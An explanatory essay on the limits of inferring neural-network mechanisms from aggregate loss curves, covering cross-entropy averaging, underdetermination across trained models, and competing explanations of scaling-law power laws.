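# What aggregate loss curves can and cannot reveal about internal mechanisms

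## What a loss curve measures

A loss curve is a graph of a neural network's average prediction error. The vertical axis shows this error as a single number, called the loss, and lower is better. The horizontal axis shows how long the network has trained, how large it is, or how much data it trained on. Engineers use the graph to check that a training run is going well. Researchers also use it as evidence about the network's internals. When the loss suddenly drops, for example, they may conclude that the network has just learned a new mechanism. This use is much harder to justify, because the graph contains no direct information about mechanisms.

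### From one token to one number

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Large language models learn mostly during pretraining, by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), points out that this can teach a model a great deal. For example, a model needs some arithmetic to predict the last token of "The square root of 4 is 2". Training adjusts the network's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training program measures how badly the network predicted a batch of text and changes the weights slightly in a direction that should reduce the error.

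The usual measure of "how badly" is the cross-entropy loss. For one token in one context it is

ℓ = −ln q(correct token | preceding tokens)

where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Cross-entropy in general compares two probability distributions, a true one p and a predicted one q, through the sum −Σ p(y) ln q(y) over all possible outcomes y. Real text supplies only one next token, so p is 1 for that token and 0 for all the others, and the sum collapses to the single term above.

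The per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 nats if it was 0.5, 2.30 if it was 0.1 and 4.61 if it was 0.01. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8 nats every time. Because the scale is logarithmic, a fall of 2 nats always means that the probability of the correct token rose by a factor of about 7.4. That could be a rise from 0.1 to 0.74, which makes an unlikely token the model's top prediction, or from 0.001 to 0.0074, which hardly any user would notice.

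The number on the graph is the mean of these per-token losses over N tokens:

L = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ

This is the aggregate loss. The identity looks trivial, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, built a whole research programme on running it in reverse, from the mean back to the tokens. It also holds for groups. Sort the tokens into any categories you like (punctuation, names, digits, closing brackets) and

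L = Σ w_g L_g

where L_g is the mean loss within group g and w_g is that group's share of all the tokens. So a loss curve is a weighted mean, and the weights are just frequencies. They have nothing to do with importance. A comma counts for exactly as much as the digit that decides a drug dose.

How much each token counts toward the loss also depends on how the average is taken. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies the same loss to particle-physics data, averages within each sequence first and then across sequences, so a token in a short sequence counts more than a token in a long one. Two teams using different averaging methods could report slightly different losses for the same model on the same data, and both be correct.

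The loss also has a floor above zero. Cross-entropy is the sum of the data's entropy, which is the unpredictability that no model can remove, and the gap between the model's distribution and the true one. Training can reduce only the gap. Nobody knows the exact entropy of natural language, so a flattening curve alone doesn't show whether the model has nearly finished learning or has merely slowed down.

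### Which curve?

People say "the loss" for several different things.

Training loss is measured on the text the network is currently learning from. Test loss (also called validation or held-out loss) is measured on text the network never trains on. When a large language model is pretrained, most batches are new to it, so the two losses tend to stay close. They can differ greatly when a small network trains repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, because it can memorise them. Grokking, when a network improves on test data long after fitting its training data, is visible only if someone plots both losses.

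Loss curves with different horizontal axes are easy to confuse. A curve of loss against training step follows one network through time, while each point on a curve of loss against model size is a different network, usually at the end of its own run. For the step curve, Wang and colleagues trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. For the model-size curve, they trained 60 networks, from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each, and tuned the settings separately for each size. For a third curve, of loss against amount of data, they trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times, on budgets from 1 billion to 35 billion tokens.

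A kink in the step curve could reflect something that happened to that network around that step. A kink in the model-size curve means that larger networks ended up different from smaller ones. It doesn't mark an event, because that axis doesn't represent time. People use words such as "emerge" for both, and they can easily start an argument with one kind of curve and finish it with the other.

### What is inside the network

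When a network processes text, its weights stay fixed and it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Most current language models are transformers, which stack layers containing two kinds of component. For each token, an attention head computes how much to draw on each earlier token and copies information to the current position accordingly. The other kind, MLPs, transform the information at each position separately.

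*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines a feature as a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. For example, "this text is in French" might be a feature. A mechanism is the computation that produces a given behaviour, and a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a mechanism. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that works with an earlier one to find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a passage contains "A B" and later another "A", the circuit raises the probability of "B".

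To identify a circuit, researchers need to run tests as well as observe the model. A common test is ablation, in which they disable a component and see which behaviour gets worse. To study how a circuit formed, they also need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular points in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) recommends storing full training trajectories for this reason. If a team saves only the final weights, the loss curve may be the only record of how training progressed.

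Features and circuits appear nowhere in the formula for the loss. They affect it only through the probabilities that come out at the end.

### The shapes and the inference

Four shapes attract most of the interpretation.

- A power law is a smooth decline of the form L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E, where a is the number of steps, the amount of data or the model size, k and α are fitted constants, and E stands for the floor. Subtract E, put both axes on a logarithmic scale, and it becomes a straight line. Scaling laws are the best-known use of this form.
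- A plateau is a stretch in which the loss barely changes.
- A sudden drop is a steep fall over a short stretch.
- A bump is a small, brief departure from the trend, easiest to see as a local peak in the rate at which the loss falls. The loss need not go up.

Some of this is in the eye of whoever draws the axes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives the mean loss of Pythia 160M, a small openly released language model, on a fixed sample of text: 3.734 nats at step 1,000, then 3.140 at step 2,000, 2.964 at step 3,000, 2.801 at step 5,000 and 2.677 at step 10,000. The loss fell by 0.594 nats in the first thousand of those steps and by only 0.124 in the last five thousand. On a linear axis the tail could pass for a plateau, though the model was still improving. (It was improving on average, anyway. During the same period its accuracy at working out which of two named people a sentence is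 about to mention fell below chance and then recovered.)

The reasoning that leads from a shape to the inside of a network has three steps:

1. Someone observes a shape in the curve.
2. They name an internal event, such as the formation of a circuit, that took place at about the same time.
3. They conclude that the event caused the shape.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) write at the start of *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden drops in loss "reveal the formation of mechanisms" for grammar and for in-context learning, a model's use of material in its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. In the most famous example, a bump in the loss curve early in training coincides with the appearance of induction heads.

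Each step needs its own evidence. The loss curve is enough to establish the first. The second requires examining the network's internals at saved checkpoints. The third requires an intervention, because many things change inside a network during any thousand steps of training, and timing alone can't show which one is the cause.

Barez and colleagues argue that most transitions are too small to show up in the aggregate curve, which they call the "crudest instrument" for detecting them. They therefore reject outright the reverse inference, which people tend to make without noticing, that a smooth curve means nothing abrupt happened inside the model. Kangaslahti and colleagues wrote their paper largely to argue against the same inference.

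### Why anyone would want it to work

Recording the loss takes almost no extra work, because training has to compute it anyway, so every run leaves a record. Studying a model's internal mechanisms takes far more effort. Barez and colleagues note that it requires computing power and researchers' time, complicates experiments and slows iteration. Researchers also have to redo much of the work for each new behaviour.

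The loss is also unusually predictable. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that laboratories forecast the final loss of a large run from its size and computing budget, and treat a departure from the forecast as an early sign of trouble. They add that nobody has managed to make similar forecasts for most of what safety depends on, including capabilities, biases and robustness. If the shape of the curve revealed when mechanisms form, developers could use it to detect, say, the arrival of a dangerous capability with little extra work, and to choose which checkpoints to inspect in detail. If it doesn't, a smooth curve is no reason for reassurance. A developer who tests a model halfway through training and then sees the loss fall smoothly to the end has learned little about what the model picked up in the second half.

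### One token in a thousand

Some arithmetic gives a sense of how much the averaging can hide. Suppose a model acquires a skill that matters for one token in every 1,000. On those tokens the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.74, so the per-token loss falls by 2 nats. That is a large improvement, the difference between usually failing and usually succeeding. Everywhere else the model stays as it was. The change in the aggregate loss is

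0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.002 nats

Pythia 160M's loss fell by 0.124 nats between steps 5,000 and 10,000, or about 0.002 nats every 80 steps. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, it fell by the same 0.002 nats every three or four steps. Even if a model learned the new skill in a single step, its loss would fall only as much as it normally does over one of these short intervals.

Noise makes the effect even harder to see. Suppose per-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, and each point on the training curve averages a fresh batch of a million tokens. Even if the tokens were independent, which they are not, the mean would vary by about 0.003 nats from batch to batch, which is larger than the effect. Measuring loss on the same test text at every checkpoint removes most of this variation, but it does not remove the routine progress.

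Researchers regularly treat much larger gaps as negligible. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to one checkpoint of a small language model, then trained the altered and unaltered copies on identical data. After 1,000 steps, the copies disagreed about the most likely next token in roughly 27% of cases, while their average losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The paper describes the loss as nearly unchanged, which is true by ordinary standards, but 0.06 nats is thirty times the effect of the skill in the example.

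A skill that lowers the loss by 2 nats on each token where it applies would have to apply to one token in 20 to lower the aggregate loss by 0.1 nats. Very common skills can do that, and so can many rarer skills learned at the same time. A skill that applies to one token in 1,000 would lower the aggregate by only 0.002 nats. Even if someone measured that drop cleanly, they could not attribute it to the skill, because a 0.2% rise in the probability of every correct token would lower the curve by the same amount.

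## Why one loss value fits many mechanisms

Even a perfect measurement of the aggregate loss, with no noise and unlimited test text, would not identify the mechanism that produced it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input.
2. Many different functions have the same average loss.
3. Many different training histories pass through the same losses.

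The same loss value can fit several incompatible explanations of how a model works, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. Training doesn't remove the problem, because it optimizes only for lower loss. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

All three premises are about what is possible, but training might almost never produce the alternatives. If a thousand runs with the same setup all ended with the same mechanism, an engineer could name the mechanism in run 1,001 without inspecting the network. The argument matters in practice only if ordinary training leads to different mechanisms.

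### Same function, different weights

A network with one input x and two hidden neurons can output x if one neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is the first minus the second. Swapping the two neurons along with their connections changes every weight, but the output is still x. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! such orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

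This proves the premise only in a trivial sense, since reshuffling a network's neurons doesn't give it a new mechanism. A more interesting possibility is that networks reach the same answers by different computations. The best-known example comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count restarts after 12.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many of the networks placed each number a on a circle at angle wa, where w is a fixed multiple of 2π/59. These networks then used one of two algorithms.

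- In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles, as the hand of a clock would. This requires multiplying the inputs together, which attention can do. The network's score for each candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
- In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle, and works out which "slice" it falls in. The score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

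The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks it towards zero when a and b sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues cut one Pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

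They then varied how much the networks could use attention, from a fixed uniform pattern to ordinary learned attention. Networks with little attention mostly learned Pizza, and those with more learned Clock, with a sharp boundary between the two that shifted as the networks got wider. Every network in the comparison had 100% validation accuracy. Most networks with that accuracy used neither algorithm in its pure form. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks had circular arrangements at all, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. The rest used lines, three-dimensional curves and other layouts that the paper leaves mostly unexplained.

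Networks with equal accuracy can still have different losses, because accuracy depends only on the top answer, while loss also depends on confidence. A Pizza network's confidence varies with a − b, so Clock and Pizza networks compute slightly different functions, and their average losses may differ too. But to tell them apart by loss, someone would first have to know what loss each algorithm produces in that architecture, and they could learn that only by examining the internals of some networks.

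Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, came closer to holding the function itself fixed. They generated text from an artificial grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly, and it was 3.196. A transformer with 235 million parameters, trained normally, reached 3.204. A second one, trained with an extra objective designed to make its internal representations less useful for other tasks, reached 3.206. The gap of 0.002 is as small as the effect of the one-token-in-a-thousand skill in the earlier example. The researchers also considered a lookup table that outputs exactly the right probabilities and therefore has the lowest possible loss.

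To compare the internals, they trained a simple classifier on each model's representations and had it identify grammatical symbols.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best loss and the least useful representations. In practice, nobody trains lookup tables or deliberately makes their models worse, so these two rows only show what is possible. The same paper has more ordinary cases. On the grammar data, larger transformers beat smaller ones by 6.9 percentage points at almost the same loss. Accuracy on a further task kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off.

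### Same average, different functions

One loss value can fit many mechanisms because aggregate loss is an average over tokens. Suppose digits and names each make up 10% of the tokens in a test set. If one model's average loss is 0.5 nats lower on digits, another's is 0.5 nats lower on names, and the two are equal on all other tokens, their aggregate losses are identical.

The exception is a pair of models exactly at the loss floor. Both match the true probabilities, so they agree on every context that occurs in the data. Real language models are not at the floor, and even if they were, they could disagree on contexts that never occur in the data, many of which come up in deployment.

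In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, and every invalid string broke both rules. A model could therefore classify all of them correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The models differed in number of layers, number of attention heads, weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights during training) and random seeds. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

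The models gave different answers on strings such as "())(()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but bad nesting. One group called nearly all of these strings valid, so they were counting. Another group rejected most of them. A small third group judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. These models could not have been using that shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have failed on half the invalid ones. A companion experiment with 79 models that turn English statements into questions also produced two groups, one using word order and one using sentence structure.

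The attention heads predicted well which rule a model would follow. On familiar strings, some heads tracked where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, and models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. But when Li and colleagues disabled the learned attention patterns, models with one type of tracking head got worse at the nesting rule, while models with another type got better. The second type of head predicted the nesting rule but interfered with it. So models that agree on both familiar and unfamiliar strings can still differ internally.

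Looking at attention doesn't settle what the mechanism is, either. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes a transformer trained on bracket strings that reached over 96% validation accuracy on a copying task. All of its readable attention patterns were misleading. The network could copy the brackets through other connections.

### Paths between two networks

A single loss value is not the only thing the loss can offer. Given two trained networks with the same architecture and weights θ_A and θ_B, researchers can blend them,

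θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

and measure the loss as α goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the networks are linearly connected. If it rises in the middle, there is a barrier between them.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) applied this to 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. All the copies had received further training in deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and they differed only in random seed. They fell into two clusters, with low loss between members of the same cluster and barriers between the clusters. Average accuracy on ordinary test data was 84.4% in the larger cluster and 83.9% in the smaller one, which had 12 members.

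The clusters differed much more on sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning, like "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The larger cluster averaged 30.1% on these pairs and the smaller 9.6%. Models in the smaller cluster treated sentences more or less as bags of words.

Half a point of ordinary accuracy is a small difference, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. On a second task, spotting duplicate questions, ordinary test performance separated the clusters more clearly than the trick questions did. Juneja and colleagues' experiment is therefore weaker evidence for underdetermination than it first appears. The averages did differ between the strategies, although they didn't show what the difference meant.

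In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether networks with different mechanisms can be connected. They count two networks as mechanistically similar if their outputs are unaffected by the same changes to the input. Two image classifiers that both ignore the background would be similar in this respect. They found that when two networks are not linearly connected, their mechanisms are dissimilar.

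Two networks with no loss barrier between them can still have different mechanisms, partly because the loss along the path is an average over familiar data. If both mechanisms work on that data, the blends may work too. The path also need not be straight. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths of nearly constant loss between models from opposite clusters, although the loss on the trick sentences rose and fell along the way. The definition of similarity also concerns only inputs and outputs, so a network that adds by Clock and one that adds by Pizza could change their answers in response to all the same input changes and still run different algorithms.

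Barriers are also easy to misread, because a large one can separate two networks with exactly the same mechanism. Halfway between the two-neuron network from earlier and its swapped copy, for example, every weight is zero, so the output is zero whatever the input. Researchers therefore have to match up the neurons before they interpret a barrier. Juneja and colleagues tried this and their clusters remained, though they acknowledge that they may have missed a better matching.

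### Same curve, different histories

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a model can lose an ability while its training loss continues to fall. A falling loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is keeping its existing abilities and adding new ones.

Researchers trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Before each character it had to label, the model saw eight labelled examples, three of them from the same class as that character. It could copy the label from the matching examples, which is in-context learning, or memorise the label of every class in its weights. Both methods gave the right answer throughout training, so the researchers needed separate tests to distinguish them. They tested copying by assigning labels at random for each prompt,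 which made memorised labels useless, and tested memory by removing the matching examples, so that the prompt no longer contained the correct label.

The training loss fell throughout, while accuracy on the copying test rose, peaked and then declined, and accuracy on the memory test rose slowly. Most of Singh and colleagues' runs lasted 50 million steps. Earlier researchers had used the same setup but stopped after 500,000, before the peak, and had no reason to think the ability would go away.

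In one experiment, in-context learning faded while the loss kept falling, but a modest penalty on large weights made it persist for as long as training continued. A falling loss in this setup is therefore compatible with either outcome. The researchers did not test large language models, and they suggest that properties of natural text, such as its many rare words, may delay the decline. The experiment refutes the general assumption that abilities persist while the loss improves, but it gives no estimate of how often real language models lose abilities this way.

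There is good evidence of a milder kind of turnover in language models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models as they trained on 300 billion tokens. One task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In Pythia 160M, an attention head in layer 4 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as days of the week, weakened late in training just as a head in layer 11 began doing the same thing. Performance on the tasks hardly changed.

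The overall algorithm for the name task stayed the same too, even though the circuit changed. Tigges and colleagues broke the algorithm into steps and measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step at each checkpoint. The scores were stable and generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, which picks out the name. Someone who wants to know which algorithm a model runs could therefore ignore the substitutions, but they would matter to anyone who had built a monitor around the layer 4 head.

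### How much background knowledge helps

People who infer mechanisms from loss curves usually also rely on their knowledge of the architecture, the data, and what other researchers have found inside similar models. If researchers keep finding the same circuits, the loss combined with this knowledge might narrow the possible mechanisms to one.

There is substantial evidence that similar mechanisms recur across models. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads formed after about 2 billion tokens in most of the Pythia models they studied, and name-copying heads after 2 to 8 billion. Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters solved the name task in broadly the same way, though the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used. But these models share a design and a training set, and the tasks are simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks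 may allow a wider range of algorithms.

Some of the apparent variety in mechanisms also comes from the tools used to find them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words at several levels of frequency, from common to rare. The circuits looked different, but those from the same model were largely interchangeable. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check the method, they trained six small transformers that used different components for two different rules, and it detected the difference. Differences between circuit diagrams are therefore poor evidence of different mechanisms, and counting diagrams is a poor way to argue for underdetermination. The result doesn't undermine the distinction between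 Clock and Pizza, which shows up in their outputs. It also doesn't measure how much mechanisms vary between training runs, since all the comparisons were between circuits from the same trained model.

Training is also more likely to reach some solutions than others with equal loss. In 2022, Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the standard training method drifts towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. By their measure, their sabotaged model was more than twice as sharp (the opposite of flat) as the normal one. However, Juneja and colleagues found that sharpness was a poor predictor of which strategy a copy of BERT had learned, so a drift towards flatness may not determine which mechanism a model learns. They also found no clear clusters in RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, which suggests that the range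 of outcomes depends on the starting point.

Bayes' rule shows how the two sources of information combine. For two candidate mechanisms A and B and an observed loss L,

P(A | L) / P(B | L) = [P(L | A) / P(L | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last ratio is the odds of A against B before anyone looks at the loss. In the BERT experiment, for example, someone who always guessed the larger cluster would be right for 88 of the 100 copies without seeing any loss values. The middle ratio is how much observing L changes those odds. If both mechanisms are equally likely to produce L, this ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If A and B are the only candidates, a loss too low for B to reach would make A certain, but that requires knowing the lowest loss B can reach.

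Those odds came from training 100 copies and testing each one. A developer who trains one very large model has to estimate them from smaller or older models, and the estimates don't always carry over to the large one. In Li and colleagues' experiment, weight decay made two-layer models more likely to learn the nesting rule but made three-layer models more likely to count.

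## Power laws and the mechanisms proposed to explain them

Many mechanisms could produce the same single loss value. A scaling curve contains many loss values, and they follow a power law. This regularity suggests, but does not prove, that something equally simple happens inside the networks. The best-known proposal is that networks learn separate skills one at a time, starting with the most common. If that is right, the shape of the curve contains information about those skills, but other explanations produce the same shape without separate skills.

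### The formula

For model size, the fitted curve is

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters and E is the loss floor, also called the irreducible loss. A sets the size of the avoidable part of the loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks. If all the models train on the same limited data, E also includes the loss caused by the shortage of data, so it is higher than the entropy of the text.

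*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the results for Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to measure scaling. With unlimited data, the fit gives E = 1.82, A = 478 and α = 0.347. The predicted loss is 2.61 nats for a model with 100 million parameters, 2.18 for one with a billion and 1.98 for one with 10 billion. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes 55% of the remaining loss above E.

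Leaving out E changes the exponent a lot. A straight line on logarithmic axes from 2.61 nats at 100 million parameters to 1.98 at 10 billion corresponds to an exponent of only 0.06. For the Pythia models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that including E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and cut the squared error of the fit almost tenfold.

### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derived the power law from three assumptions:

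1. What a model has to learn comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model has either learned it or not.
2. Models learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequencies with which text requires the quanta follow a power law.

Under the third assumption, the k-th most common skill helps with a fraction

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

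of all tokens. The constant ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over every k, and dividing by it makes the fractions add up to 1. Now suppose that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that the loss on the token is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] · n^(−α)

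If we approximate the sum over unlearned skills with an integral, the excess loss falls as n^(−α), although no individual skill follows a power law.

If α = 0.5 and b − a = 2 nats, the excess loss is 0.153 nats after 100 skills, 0.077 after 400 and 0.015 after 10,000. The 100th skill applies to about one token in 2,600, so learning it lowers the aggregate loss by less than 0.001 nats, and thousands of steps this small look like a smooth curve.

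If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the exponent for model size is α. If a model needs some fixed number of examples to learn a skill, a dataset of D tokens supports about D^(1/(α+1)) skills, so the exponent for data is α/(α+1). *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and tests it on data with five different frequency distributions. The formula predicts exponents from 0.231 to 0.524, and the measured values ran from 0.240 to 0.550.

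The formula does less well on real language models. It predicts a data exponent of 0.258 from the Chinchilla fit's size exponent of 0.347, but the fitted data exponent is 0.367. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which a network starts learning each skill only after finishing the previous one. This model predicts equal exponents for size and steps, which is closer to published results. Both models fail if the frequency of the k-th skill falls as 1/k, roughly as word frequencies do, because they then predict a size exponent of zero.

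Researchers already use the quantization model to guide design, so it matters whether the skills it assumes are real. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) relies on the model to argue that more expressive architectures scale better, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a joint law for model size and data.

### The evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task that satisfied their assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, each requiring the network to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, and the average over all of them followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills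 into the data.

They then measured the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. Borrowing from genetics, they called the first kind of token monogenic, meaning that it depends on one skill, and the second polygenic, meaning that it depends on many.

This distinction can fit almost any result, because a sharp drop counts as one skill and a gradual decline as many. A loss curve therefore could not be evidence against the hypothesis unless someone identified the skills independently. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that treating learning as a smooth process might be simpler, and they say that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

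They did try to identify the skills independently. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then grouped tokens with similar patterns of effects. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model continued a numerical sequence. But *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the discovered quanta often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory largely ignores how skills build on one another.

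The sizes of the groups should also follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues expected a slope of −1.08, based on a size exponent of 0.083, and measured −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agreement is weak evidence because other exponents also predict slopes within 0.2 of the measurement. Their fit left out E, and nearly doubling the exponent to correct for that would give a slope of about −1.16. Chinchilla's exponent would give −1.35.

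Wang and colleagues have since provided much better evidence that improvement on individual tokens is concentrated in time. They fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with one main drop, and called the centre of the drop the token's learning time. The same token tended to improve at about the same point in runs with different random seeds, so noise is unlikely to explain the pattern. When they gave every token a drop of the same average shape, keeping only the differences in learning time, they could still reconstruct how fast the aggregate loss fell with training steps, data and model size.

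The power law therefore seems to depend mainly on when tokens improve. But the learning times also follow a power law, and this result doesn't explain why. A fitted sigmoid can also be gradual, since its width is one of the fitted values. A token that improved in several stages would still get a single learning time. Wang and colleagues describe the sigmoid as a tool for extracting the main drop, not as an exact account of learning.

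They also used the learning times to choose training data. Starting from step 2,000 of a run, they favoured samples containing many tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. The learning times therefore contain useful information about training, but they don't show that tokens learned at the same time depend on the same circuit.

### Explanations without separate skills

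Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the power law's exponent depends on the dimension of the data. An image has thousands of pixel values, but realistic images vary in far fewer ways, so they occupy something like a curved surface (a manifold) of much lower dimension d. Suppose a network approximates the right answer by dividing this surface into patches, and the number of patches grows with N. The width of each patch then shrinks as N^(−1/d), and the error falls as a power of the width, which gives a power law whose exponent is inversely proportional to d. This explanation predicts that a separate measurement of d should match the exponent. Their cleanest test used artificial data whose dimension they could choose. For language, Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

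**The spectrum of the data.** Statisticians can split the variation in a dataset into independent patterns, called modes, and rank them by strength. The list of strengths is the spectrum. In a kernel method, a type of learning algorithm whose features stay fixed, strong modes are easiest to learn, and the remaining error comes mostly from weak ones. If the strengths follow a power law, so does the error. The mathematics is nearly the same as in the quantization model, with a sum over unlearned modes instead of unlearned skills. However, an algorithm can learn a mode gradually. The theory predicts the test loss from the measured spectrum, not just the exponent, and this works for kernel methods. According to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), the theory offers only limited guidance for language models because they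 learn their features during training.

A language model has to represent far more features than its width m, the number of values in each internal representation. It can't give every feature its own perpendicular direction, so the directions overlap and the features interfere, which is called **superposition**. When many directions are well arranged in m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so the resulting error should halve when the width doubles.

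Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this in a small network that had to reconstruct lists of features. When they trained the network to keep only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as the quantization model predicts. When they encouraged superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for power-law, exponential and linear frequency distributions, except when the frequencies were very uneven.

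The theory also predicts that overlaps between the token directions in a real model's output layer shrink as 1/m. Liu and colleagues found roughly this in four families of language models, along with a loss exponent for width of 0.91 ± 0.04. The overlap result is a weak test because directions chosen at random in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), a later position paper, extends this to a general claim that the data mostly affects the coefficients in scaling laws, not the exponents. They argue that loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and as the inverse of depth because successive layers average out each other's errors. If they are right, the exponent contains almost no information about what a network has learned. Their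 theory also predicts the best ratio of width to depth, about 64 for Chinchilla, and real models cluster near it. But by their own calculation, any ratio from 20 to 180 would raise the avoidable loss by less than 5%, so this test is not very demanding either.

**The hierarchy of language.** Words form phrases and phrases form sentences, so distant words are related, but less strongly than neighbouring ones. Cagnetta and colleagues derived an exponent from this in three steps:

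1. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β). With P training tokens, sampling noise falls as P^(−1/2). A model can use a token n positions back only if the correlation is stronger than the noise, so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)).
2. As the context gets longer, the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−γ).
3. If the model quickly learns to use whatever context is available, its excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

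They measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both agreed with the loss curves of models trained on those datasets. The loss curves for different context lengths also collapsed onto a single curve after rescaling, as the theory predicts.

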